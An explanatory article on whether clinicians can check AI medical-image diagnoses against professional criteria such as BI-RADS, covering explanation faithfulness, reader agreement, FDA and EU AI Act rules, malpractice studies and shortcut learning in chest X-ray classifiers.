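# Interpretability in AI medical image diagnosis: can clinicians check a model's decision against professional criteria?

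## What does a clinician check when reading a medical image, and what does an AI system give them?

Interpretability, in medical imaging, is the degree to which a person can understand how an AI system got from an image to its output. These systems read mammograms (X-rays of the breast), chest X-rays, CT scans and photographs of skin, and return a label such as "suspicious" or a number between 0 and 100. A radiologist or other specialist usually stays responsible for the diagnosis, so they must decide whether to accept the output. To decide on good grounds, they need a standard to compare it with, and the obvious one is their *professional criteria*, the signs and scoring rules their specialty has published for its members. An output is *checkable* when a clinician can compare the reasons for it with the image and those criteria, and accept or reject it on that basis.

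### From image to diagnosis

To read a mammogram, a radiologist finds the abnormality, describes it in agreed terms, assigns it a category, and weighs the result with the patient's history. Kaplan and Aydemir (2026), in *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?*, trace the agreed terms to the late 1980s, when reports varied between institutions and vague phrasing was common. In response, the American College of Radiology (ACR) developed the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), first published in 1992. A 1999 US regulation then required every mammography report to include a final BI-RADS category.

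In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman without symptoms has a screening mammogram that shows a white patch 14 mm across in the upper outer part of her left breast. The radiologist must first decide whether the patch is a mass. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) defines a mass as three-dimensional, visible in two different projections or on consecutive slices of a tomosynthesis scan (a mammogram taken in layers), with an outline that bulges outward at least in part. A patch visible in only one projection is called an "asymmetry" and is often overlapping normal tissue.

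This one is a mass, so the radiologist picks one term from each of three lists:

- **Shape** can be oval, lobulated, round or irregular. This mass has sharp-angled protrusions and fits none of the smoother shapes, so it is irregular.
- **Margin** can be circumscribed (at least 75% of the edge is sharp), obscured by neighbouring tissue, indistinct or spiculated. Lines radiate from this mass, so it is spiculated.
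- **Density** compares the mass with an equal volume of the breast's glandular tissue. This mass blocks more X-rays than such tissue would, so it has high density.

Then comes the category, which ties the description to a likelihood of cancer and a next step.

| BI-RADS category | Likelihood of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0, incomplete | none given | more imaging, or comparison with earlier mammograms |
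| 1, negative; 2, benign | essentially 0% | routine screening |
| 3, probably benign | above 0%, up to 2% | follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4A, low suspicion | above 2%, up to 10% | biopsy |
| 4B, moderate suspicion | above 10%, up to 50% | biopsy |
| 4C, high suspicion | above 50%, below 95% | biopsy |
| 5, highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | biopsy |
| 6, cancer already proven by biopsy | none given | treatment |

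Suppose the radiologist chooses 4C. In BI-RADS, the radiologist uses the descriptors to judge which category fits, whereas the seven-point checklist for melanoma adds up points. Radiology Assistant's teaching page *BI-RADS for Mammography and Ultrasound 2013* lists a mass with the same three descriptors under category 4 and gives the likelihood of malignancy for high-density masses as 70%. A colleague could choose category 5 for the invented patient without making an obvious mistake, and would also send her for a biopsy.

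The clinician considers the patient's history last. Radiating lines can come from an old surgical scar as well as from a carcinoma, so a previous operation at that spot would matter, as would an earlier mammogram showing the same patch. The 2025 edition also separates the category from the management decision. Kaplan and Aydemir explain that two patients in the same category may now get different recommendations because their circumstances differ.

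The criteria also change. Until 2025, a radiologist could call a finely wavy edge "microlobulated", which counted as a suspicious margin. ACR (2025) dropped the term, told radiologists to call such a margin indistinct, and brought back "lobulated" as a shape. A program trained on reports from before the change is trained on a term that is no longer standard.

### How an image classifier arrives at a score

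A computer stores a mammogram as a grid of brightness values. An image classifier is a very long formula that turns this grid into a number, using many adjustable values called weights. Developers train it on images whose outcome they already know, for instance from biopsy. For each image, a training algorithm measures how far the classifier's number is from the right answer, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the formula gives high numbers to most images with cancer and low numbers to most of the others.

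Nobody has to define a spiculated margin for the model. It may learn to respond to radiating lines or to something else that accompanies cancer in the training images, and training reinforces both equally.

*On the Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Reyes, Meier and colleagues, 2020) contrasts deep neural networks, the kind of classifier now standard for images, with a simple model that predicts cancer from smoking status, age and family history. The simple model has one weight per feature, so a doctor can read the weights and object to them. A deep network has far too many weights for that. People call it a black box, although Reyes and colleagues point out that a human could in theory follow every computation. Doing so wouldn't help much, because a single weight doesn't stand for anything a radiologist has a name for.

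Lunit's Insight MMG, a commercial mammography system, gives each breast a suspicion score from 0 to 100%. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) followed the vendor's advice and treated any score above 10% as a recall, meaning that the woman would come back for more tests. Such a percentage is not necessarily a probability in the BI-RADS sense. Unless the developer has adjusted the scale to match cancer rates, a score of 94% doesn't mean that 94 in 100 masses with that score are cancer.

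### What the devices display

Products differ in how much they show the clinician, and US regulation sorts them by intended use. A triage device runs before anyone opens the case and flags suspicious examinations so that a clinician reads them sooner. It puts no marks on the image. A detection device marks regions while the clinician is reading. A diagnosis device gives a score or category to help characterise a finding, but doesn't mark lesions across the whole examination. Some products combine detection with diagnosis. Very few work without a clinician. For the 14 mm mass, a triage device would move the woman up the queue, a detection device would draw a box around the mass, and a combined device would add a score to the box.

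What can the radiologist check in each case? It helps to give the same mass four different outputs.

An AI system may give a radiologist only a score, such as "Malignant, 94%." *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, asks readers to imagine a pathology report containing only a line like this. The radiologist can check whether the number roughly agrees with her own impression of the breast. She can't check the reasons for it, because the screen shows none, and she can't be sure it refers to the mass she is looking at. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* provides some evidence for this last concern. It describes five breasts, containing eight cancers in total, in which the AI's score for the breast disagreed with its scores for individual lesions. The breast score would have led to a correct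 recall in all five, but the AI failed to localise four of the eight cancers correctly. Such cases were uncommon (the system failed to localise 13 cancers in the whole dataset, or 4%), but a bare score doesn't show which cases they are.

**A score with a heat map** lets the radiologist check location. The heat map is a coloured overlay marking the regions that an algorithm ranks as most important to the output. If the colour is on the mass, the score at least appears to relate to the mass. If it is on the armpit, she has a reason to look there or to distrust the score. But the map doesn't show which property of the mass mattered, and BI-RADS is about properties. The score could depend on the radiating lines, the density, the size, or a texture too fine for her to see.

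A system may give **a list of signs with a category**, such as "Irregular, spiculated, high density; 4C." This is the first output that a clinician can check line by line against professional criteria. She can look for the radiating lines that "spiculated" describes and ask whether the three signs justify 4C. She can also agree that the shape is irregular but read the margin as indistinct. She can't see whether the program derived 4C from the three signs or produced the category and the signs separately.

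Under the 2025 edition, a mammography report covers the indication, comparison with earlier images, technique, breast density, findings, assessment and recommendation, in that order. An AI program might write: "Irregular, spiculated, high-density mass, 14 mm, upper outer left breast, new since 2024. Category 4C. Biopsy recommended." This gives the clinician more to check, since she can measure the mass and open the 2024 mammogram, but it also leaves more room for error. If the program never received the 2024 images, it had no basis for writing "new since 2024", and the clinician can't tell that from the wording.

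### Faithful and plausible explanations

The heat map, the signs and the report all serve as explanations of the score. An explanation is *plausible* if it looks right to a clinician and *faithful* if it reports what drove the model's output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* makes this distinction and notes that an explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose the heat map highlights the spiculated mass, where the radiologist would have pointed, but most of the cancers in the training data came from one manufacturer's machine, and the score of 94 depends more on the look of that machine's images than on the mass. The explanation is then plausible but unfaithful. This scenario is realistic, since the same review reports that mammography models trained on a single manufacturer's images have picked up such vendor-specific features.

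In the reverse case, the heat map highlights a corner of the image that contains only a technician's marker, and the marker did raise the model's score. The radiologist finds the map absurd, but it is faithful and exposes a fault in the model. The mass may well be cancer in both cases, so the final diagnosis won't distinguish between them.

The review calls the plausible but unfaithful explanation arguably the more worrying case, because nobody can tell it from a sound one by looking. To test whether the radiating lines affect the model's score, someone with access to the model could erase them digitally and run the image again. If the score stays at 94, an explanation that names spiculation is probably unfaithful. A radiologist who has only the finished output can't run this test, so she can judge whether the explanation is plausible but has to take its faithfulness on trust.

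### How researchers score readers, and how far readers agree

Two figures describe how well a reader performs, whether the reader is a person or a program. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases the reader calls diseased, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases the reader calls healthy. Lowering the recall threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because it catches more cancers and also calls back more healthy women. A fair comparison therefore holds one of the two fixed. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the researchers set the AI's threshold so that its sensitivity equalled that of the average human reader. The AI then wrongly recalled 107 breasts, a specificity of 87.9%, while the average human wrongly recalled 184, a specificity of 79.2%. A third figure, the area under the curve (AUC), summarizes performance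 across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without cancer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Van Winkel and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.847 and 0.946 for Insight MMG on six sets of mammograms.

Much of the evidence on clinicians and AI comes from *reader studies*, in which clinicians read a fixed set of images under controlled conditions, often once with AI and once without. The design allows clean comparisons, but the conditions are artificial. Researchers usually include a much higher proportion of disease cases than clinicians normally see. Cancer made up 15 to 42% of the examinations in the collections that van Winkel and colleagues drew on, while screening finds about 4 to 6 cancers per 1,000 women. The readers in their study had only the images, with no other information about the patients, and knew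 that the cases were probably hard.

That study also measured how often specialists agree about the signs, which limits any check against professional criteria. Fourteen radiologists from nine countries described 26 cancers using the terms in the 2013 edition of BI-RADS. The researchers scored agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For the 15 cancers that the AI had missed, kappa was 0.27 for shape, 0.29 for margin and 0.20 for density. For the 11 that human readers had missed, it was 0.18, 0.20 and 0.26.

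These numbers are low partly because every case was one on which a human reader and the AI had already disagreed. More than half of the answers about shape were "not applicable", so the radiologists often disagreed about whether there was a mass to describe. A 2006 benchmark, *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography*, found better agreement on shape and margin (0.48 for both), but only 0.18 on density and 0.28 on the final category. Some cancers are hard to describe with any lexicon. In *Histological Patterns and Mammographic Presentation of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*, two radiologists gave fully matching descriptions of only 33 of 141 tumours. The 2025 revision of BI-RADS should help in theory, but Kaplan and Aydemir found no proof yet that it does.

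The criteria are still useful even though readers often disagree about which category to assign. In the 2006 study, 6% of the category 4A findings were malignant, against 15% of those in 4B, so the categories did sort patients by risk. But the disagreement makes a mismatch between the program and a radiologist harder to interpret. If the program reports a spiculated margin on the 14 mm mass and the radiologist sees an indistinct one, the program may be wrong, but a second radiologist might have agreed with it. A mismatch is stronger evidence of an error when it involves a sign that readers identify consistently. *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon*, on mammograms taken with a contrast agent, reports a kappa of 0.82 for identifying microcalcifications, the tiny calcium deposits that can accompany early cancer. A radiologist who finds no microcalcifications where the program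 reported them therefore has a much stronger reason to reject its output than one who disagrees only about whether the density is equal or high.

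## What do clinicians, professional guidance and the law require an AI system to show?

A radiologist can dispute a spiculated margin only if the program has reported one, and an image classifier can work without reporting such signs. Medical imaging researchers have published several lists of what an AI system should show a clinician. Parts of those lists come close to asking for professional criteria, but developers don't have to follow them. US and EU regulators can compel developers, but their rules for imaging AI mostly concern the product as a whole, such as its performance in testing, and contain much less about the reasons for a particular score.

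### Five elements of interpretability

Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, started from the tasks people use medical images for, such as diagnosis, staging and treatment planning, and worked out what a person would need to know about a model in each. They chose not to start from existing explanation methods because that would have limited the list to what is already feasible. They identified five elements of interpretability, which the table applies to the invented 58-year-old patient with a 14 mm spiculated mass.

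| Element | What the clinician learns | Example for the 14 mm mass |
|---|---|---|
| Localizability | where the features behind the prediction are | a coloured patch over the mass |
| Visual recognizability | what those features look like | "bright, with lines running outward" |
| Physical attribution | what the features are in physical or clinical terms | "high density, spiculated margin" |
| Model transparency | how the model turns an input into an output | the rule that leads from the signs to category 4C |
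| Actionability | what somebody can do with the information | biopsy the mass, or repair a model that reacts to a marker in the corner |

How something looks in an image is easily confused with a physical property of the tissue. For example, a radiologist can agree that a patch is "bright", which describes the pixels, but reject the claim that the breast tissue has "high density", because display settings can also make a patch look bright.

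Wang and colleagues consider heat maps to provide only localizability. They consider methods that name clinical signs to provide physical attribution and sometimes visual recognizability, since a phrase like "irregular dots" also describes what is visible in the image.

They don't think every product needs all five elements. One of their examples is a program that screens retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, and sends suspicious cases to a clinician. They put location first for this program and consider physical attribution relatively unimportant, because doctors already understand the disease well and the program is only an initial screen. In their other clinical example, a diagnostic aid for breast cancer, they want the program to connect its output to the features in BI-RADS.

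The reasoning about retinopathy works for the photographs the program flags, because a clinician will look at those anyway. It doesn't help when the program labels a diseased eye healthy, because a clinician may never look at that photograph.

Wang and colleagues define localizability as showing where the features driving the prediction are, so an unfaithful heat map wouldn't qualify. But none of the list's five elements is a test of faithfulness.

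### How often developers consulted clinicians

A table of weights may be transparent to the engineer who built the model but useless to a radiologist. For this reason, *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) treats transparency as a relationship between a model and a particular group of users, not as a property of the model. A developer therefore can't establish transparency without finding out about the users.

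Their systematic review screened 2,508 records from January 2012 to July 2021 and kept 68 studies whose goal was to build transparent models for medical images. None reported that the team had researched users' needs before building the model. Only three evaluated the result with end users. Thirty specified the end users, who were clinicians in every case.

These numbers are bad, though they may overstate how isolated the engineers were. Clinicians and engineers co-wrote 33 of the papers, and a radiologist on the team could have shaped the design in conversations that the methods section didn't report. The search is also five years old, so it doesn't show whether practice has improved since.

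Chen and colleagues responded with a design guideline called INTRPRT, after the six themes of their review (incorporation, interpretability, target, reporting, prior and task). A developer who follows it first specifies the clinical situation and the users, then justifies the chosen form of transparency, and shows that the model really follows that justification. After that come the presentation, the accuracy figures and a test of whether the transparency works. The part that matters most here is a scale for the justification:

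- **Level 0:** the developer has not investigated the users.
- **Level 1:** the developer has asked users once, for instance in a survey, without going back to them about the conclusions.
- **Level 2:** the developer relies on public evidence about users, such as clinical guidelines or peer-reviewed studies.
- **Level 3:** the developer and the users have revised the design together over several rounds.

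A project that uses published professional criteria starts at Level 2. Chen and colleagues give BI-RADS as an example. Developers of a program that tries to reproduce it can assume that radiologists know the terms. They also know in advance which intermediate results to collect labels for (shape, margin and density, in the case of a mass). Twenty-eight of the 68 studies started from clinical guidelines or similar prior knowledge.

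But the labels must come from radiologists, who often disagree about margins and densities, and a program trained on those labels learns the disagreement too. Level 2 shows only that users know the terms, not whether a radiologist would notice a wrong one on the screen, so Chen and colleagues want a final test with users even when the design is based on a guideline.

Some tasks have no professional criteria. For example, models can predict a patient's ethnicity from a chest X-ray, but nobody has published signs that a radiologist could use to do the same, so a clinician has nothing to compare the model's reasons with. Chen and colleagues consider testing with users essential for such tasks, because even Level 2 may be unachievable.

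### Faithfulness before plausibility

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) bases five guidelines on feedback from thirty neurosurgeons, the research literature and pilot experiments. The neurosurgeons tried a prototype that graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, then rated its heat maps and commented on the system in interviews and questionnaires. The guidelines are that an explanation should be understandable without technical knowledge, relevant to clinical decisions, truthful, "informatively plausible", and quick enough to compute that nobody has to wait for it.

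To be clinically relevant, an explanation has to fit the way physicians read images. Jin and colleagues describe two steps. The physician first finds the key features and identifies what is wrong with them, then reasons from those features to a diagnosis. A coloured patch on the image helps the physician find the features but not reason from them to a diagnosis.

Truthfulness is their word for faithfulness. To measure it, a developer can remove parts of the image in the explanation's order of importance, starting with the most important, and record how fast the model's performance falls. If it barely falls, the explanation ranked the wrong parts highest. A developer can also build artificial images in which only one known feature separates the classes, and check whether the explanation highlights that feature.

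Jin and colleagues want explanations to have informative plausibility, meaning that their plausibility should rise and fall with the correctness of the output rather than always be as high as possible. Suppose an AI system reads 100 mammograms and gets 10 wrong. If its explanations look sensible in all 100 cases, they don't help the radiologist spot the errors. If they instead look odd in 8 of the 10 errors and in 5 of the 90 correct readings, then 8 of the 13 odd explanations accompany an error, and an odd explanation is a useful warning.

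Jin and colleagues put faithfulness first because clinicians assume that an explanation shows how the model reached its decision. A neurosurgeon who sees an absurd heat map rejects the AI's suggestion, and if the map was unfaithful, she may have rejected a correct suggestion. Conversely, a developer who picks the explanation method that physicians like best may end up with explanations that look convincing even when the model is wrong. Jin and colleagues also refuse to treat a physician's own markings on the image as the right answer for an explanation, because the model may have used something else, in which case a faithful explanation should differ from those markings.

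Jin and colleagues applied the guidelines to 16 common heat-map methods on two clinical tasks. The methods were understandable and partly relevant but failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility. The team recommended none of them for clinical use.

Savage, Sulam and colleagues set the same order of priorities in a framework published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2026. It requires technical robustness, adaptation to the users, and a match between the explanation and the clinical task. Robustness comes first and includes checking that an explanation changes when the model or the image changes.

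The third requirement is the most useful for someone choosing a product. A surgeon planning a biopsy needs a location. A clinician staging a disease needs measurements and named findings, because staging often depends on thresholds. Estimating a child's bone age involves no single abnormality, so similar example images help more than a highlighted spot. Savage and colleagues also accept that simple tasks may need very little, such as an outline around an aneurysm that is being measured.

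Their second requirement could conflict with the first. They suggest adapting explanations to individual users with techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the outputs people prefer. People tend to prefer what looks right to them, so this training could make explanations more plausible but less faithful, which is what Jin and colleagues warned about. Savage and colleagues say that reliability needs rechecking as the explanations change. They assign that monitoring to the hospitals and clinics that use the system, but a small hospital may not have anyone who can do it.

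### Which requirement amounts to checking against professional criteria?

All four groups want explanations suited to the specific task and user, rather than one standard display for every product. Of the four, Wang and colleagues come closest to professional criteria with their physical attribution, because radiologists already use signs such as "spiculated" and "high density" to describe a mass.

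To check an output, the radiologist also needs to see how the named signs led to the category. Wang and colleagues include this under model transparency, and Jin and colleagues include it under clinical relevance. The signs must also be the ones the model used, which Jin and colleagues call truthfulness.

Clinicians can't test at the screen whether an explanation is truthful, so it would make sense for a regulator to require developers to test this, or at least to publish the result.

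### When US law treats software as a medical device

In the US, software for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress made an exception for some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document of 29 January, explains how the agency interprets that exception. The guidance isn't binding, but the four criteria in it come from the statute, and software has to meet all of them to escape device regulation:

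1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic instrument such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, for example symptoms, a laboratory result or a practice guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

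A program that reads mammograms does not meet the first criterion. FDA interprets "medical image" broadly to include X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology slides and dermatology photographs. An ordinary phone photo counts if software analyses it for a medical purpose. FDA also treats measuring a nodule as analysis.

So a program that prints "Malignant, 94%" is a device, and so is one that lists every sign, cites the BI-RADS definition and shows how it reached category 4C. FDA's examples of devices include software that analyzes the size, shape and appearance of an abnormality in an image and gives the clinician a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The fourth criterion, on independent review, is the only one about whether a clinician can check the output, and it does not affect the legal status of imaging AI.

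FDA treats software differently if a radiologist reads the image and the software works only from her written findings. It counts a radiology report, such as a statement that a BI-RADS category 4 lesion is present, as medical information under the second criterion. For example, a radiologist might type "irregular, spiculated, high density, 14 mm" and have the program draft a summary, with a diagnostic recommendation from clinical guidelines, for her to revise and sign. If that recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one, the program doesn't strictly meet the third criterion, because it gives a specific output where the law allows options. But FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against such software if it meets the other criteria. If the program measured the 14 mm from the image itself, FDA would oversee it as a device.

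Software that uses written findings rather than images can still count as a device. FDA gives two examples about stroke in which software uses only a radiologist's findings and other recorded information. One determines whether to start a particular drug, and the other whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. FDA considers both to be devices because they give a specific directive and the decision is urgent.

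### What FDA means by independent review

Although the fourth criterion doesn't decide the status of imaging AI, FDA's comments on it are the most detailed official account of what a clinician would need to check a program's recommendation. The agency recommends that the software or its labelling state the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients. It should also identify the input data and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, with a description of the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should include relevant details about the individual patient and mention any missing or corrupted data. FDA recommends providing this background information even if the algorithm is complex or a trade secret. It also warns against giving clinicians too much detail and recommends putting the most relevant information first.

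FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. Its first example is matching the patient's data to the criteria in practice guidelines. This is very close to requiring that clinicians be able to check an output against professional criteria, but the guidance is about software that isn't allowed to analyze medical images.

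FDA also gives an example of a mammography program that fails. The software takes findings from a woman's latest mammography report and other information in her record, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The labelling gives the purpose, users, patients and outputs, and the decision isn't urgent. FDA still classifies the software as a device, for three reasons. The clinician can't tell which items the program took from the record or the report. The clinician also isn't told whether the developers kept their training and validation data separate, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity, so she can't judge whether the results apply to her own patients. And she can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

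The last of these gives the reason for a particular output, whereas the others concern the product in general. A radiologist who learned that breast density and a previous biopsy had driven the recommendation could check both in the patient's record. But the guidance includes no test of whether the variables shown actually influenced the output, so a developer could meet the FDA's recommendation with a list that is plausible but inaccurate.

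FDA defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestion. The bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because nothing prompted her (an error of omission). FDA expects the bias to grow when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has no time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, however well its output is explained.

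That rule is sensible but awkward for radiology. A triage device for suspected strokes may come with an excellent explanation, but by FDA's own reasoning, the person reading it probably won't have time to review it. Screening mammography is less urgent, but a radiologist with a long list of examinations also has little time for each one.

### What FDA asks of imaging devices

FDA's guidance on decision support does not set the requirements for software that counts as a device, which are covered by other rules. For products that combine detection with diagnosis, federal regulation 21 CFR 892.2090 requires the labelling to describe the intended patients and users, the reading protocol, the inputs and outputs, the compatible imaging equipment, and the situations in which the product may fail. The labelling must also include a detailed summary of performance testing.

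A hospital can use the labelling to check whether the test population resembled its own patients and whether the product works with its scanners. But all of these items describe the product, so a radiologist looking at the 14 mm mass can't use them to find out why it scored 94.

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), from the FDA's Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories, is a framework for assessing the explanation features of imaging AI. It separates plausibility from fidelity (also called faithfulness) and calls for independent tests of each. It also includes clinical relevance, meaning that an explanation should concern what matters for the task. If a program estimates breast density, for example, its explanation should focus on the dense tissue. An explanation that highlights the edge of the breast might look plausible to some readers, but it would have little to do with density.

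A developer who followed this framework would have to show that an explanation was faithful, which neither the decision-support guidance nor the labelling list requires. However, the framework is a research publication, and developers do not have to follow it to sell a device. *Evaluating Explainability* appeared in a journal in January 2026, the same month as the new guidance, but the two strands of FDA work have no formal connection.

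### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. An AI system that is a medical device is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, as is usual for diagnostic software in Europe.

Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the "deployer", here the hospital or practice, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy and known limitations and, "where applicable", describe any technical means the system has of explaining its output. Many current systems are opaque, and it's unclear whether they can satisfy Article 13, or whether a bare score would be enough. A hospital might argue that it can't interpret "94%" without knowing the reasons, while the developer might reply that the instructions state how often a score of 94% turns out to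 be cancer.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of automation bias. This assumes that the clinician has grounds for overriding the system, but the article doesn't specify what those grounds should be. Professional criteria would be the natural choice in radiology, but the Act covers AI in products as different as lifts and recruitment software, and it doesn't list clinical signs.

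Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. The right applies only to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices are high-risk under a separate provision, so a woman whose mammogram an AI system has read generally can't invoke Article 86. Systems for triaging emergency patients are an exception, because Annex III lists them. Even where the right applies, it covers the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision, and a hospital could explain both without mentioning any feature of the image.

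None of the high-risk duties apply to medical devices yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, including medical devices.

Even the August 2028 date is uncertain, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the medical device regulations that would move devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. If the EU adopts the proposal in that form, Articles 13 and 14 will affect imaging AI only to the extent that the EU adds similar duties to device law.

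### What mock jurors expected of the radiologist

Regulation applies to developers, but a patient whose cancer was missed may sue the radiologist. A jury then decides whether the radiologist met their duty of care, and the AI's output can become evidence.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that the effect weakened when participants also learned the AI's error rates. This makes sense, since overruling an AI looks less careless when jurors know it often raises false alarms than when they imagine it is always right.

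The same research group then tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects mock jurors' judgments. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published the experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a hypothetical malpractice case in which the radiologist missed an abnormality that the AI had detected. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Nearly 75% of the mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

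If the jurors were divided evenly between the versions, the difference of about 22 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The effect is probably real but could be half as large. Even with two readings, more than half the jurors found against the radiologist.

Since the radiologist missed the same abnormality in both versions, the jurors must have been responding to the procedure. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that they may reward deliberate professional judgment, and that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. The second explanation is a little odd, because this radiologist disagreed with the AI. Jurors may have felt that someone who looked twice had tried harder.

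Bernstein and colleagues also expect double reading to help patients, because a radiologist who has formed her own view before seeing the AI's result should be less likely to anchor on it. They present this as theory, and the experiment couldn't confirm it because no participant read a real scan. Double reading would also take more time.

AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict the outcome of real cases, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality. Jurors might be lenient because both missed it, or they might decide that the radiologist relied on a faulty system. The experiment also left out false alarms. A radiologist who follows a wrong "Malignant, 94%" and orders a needless biopsy could also face a complaint. But if juries mostly punish missed findings, radiologists will be tempted to recall every patient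 the AI flags.

Bernstein and colleagues varied how the radiologist worked but did not examine how much the AI explained. An output that is easier to check might be a legal risk for the radiologist who checks it. If the program had displayed only a score, she could tell the jury that she saw no reason to believe it. That defence is harder if the program had displayed "irregular, spiculated, high density; 4C" and she looked at the mass and disagreed.

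## How can a model reach the right diagnosis for reasons a clinician would reject?

Regulators mostly ask developers to show how often a model is right, and a model can be right by relying on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. In the earlier mammogram example, the shortcut was the technician's marker that raised the score.

### A worked example with two hospitals

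In a hypothetical example, hospitals A and B each give a developer 1,000 chest X-rays to train a pneumonia classifier. Hospital A treats sicker patients, so 30% of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 1% of hospital B's. The hospitals also put different markers in the corners of their X-rays. The classifier can therefore reduce its error during training by giving higher scores to images with hospital A's marker. Suppose it learns nothing else, and gives every image from A a score of 30 and every image from B a score of 1.

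Calculating the AUC means comparing every image that shows pneumonia with every image that doesn't. The classifier gets one point if the image with pneumonia scores higher, and half a point for a tie. The pooled collection has 310 images with pneumonia (300 from A, 10 from B) and 1,690 without (700 from A, 990 from B), which makes 523,900 pairs.

| Image with pneumonia | Image without | Number of pairs | Which scores higher? | Points |
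|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | from B | 300 × 990 = 297,000 | the one with pneumonia | 297,000 |
| from A | from A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | tie | 105,000 |
| from B | from B | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | tie | 4,950 |
| from B | from A | 10 × 700 = 7,000 | the one without | 0 |

The classifier gets 406,950 points out of 523,900, an AUC of 0.78. Within hospital A, however, all 1,000 images have the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The same is true within hospital B. Someone who saw only the overall AUC could mistake the classifier for a mediocre but genuine pneumonia detector.

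The classifier also gives its higher score to 300 of the 310 patients with pneumonia. A clinician who looks up one of those patients finds a high score and a diseased lung, so has no reason to doubt the classifier.

### Pneumonia, surgical ink and COVID-19

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH test images by hospital alone, without looking at them, gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

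A neural network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled score is well above the score for either hospital, as the invented example would lead one to expect. The network scored 0.815 on images from Indiana, which had supplied no training images.

The researchers also showed that a network could identify the hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH cases, so the shortcut was available. To test whether networks used it, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates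 were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on pooled images but 0.641 in Indiana, so a developer who looked only at the pooled results would have picked the network that did worse in Indiana.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia. A shortcut can also inflate a test result without making the model worse than the alternatives. The network trained on both hospitals' original data did better in Indiana than the networks trained on one hospital alone, which scored 0.756 and 0.725.

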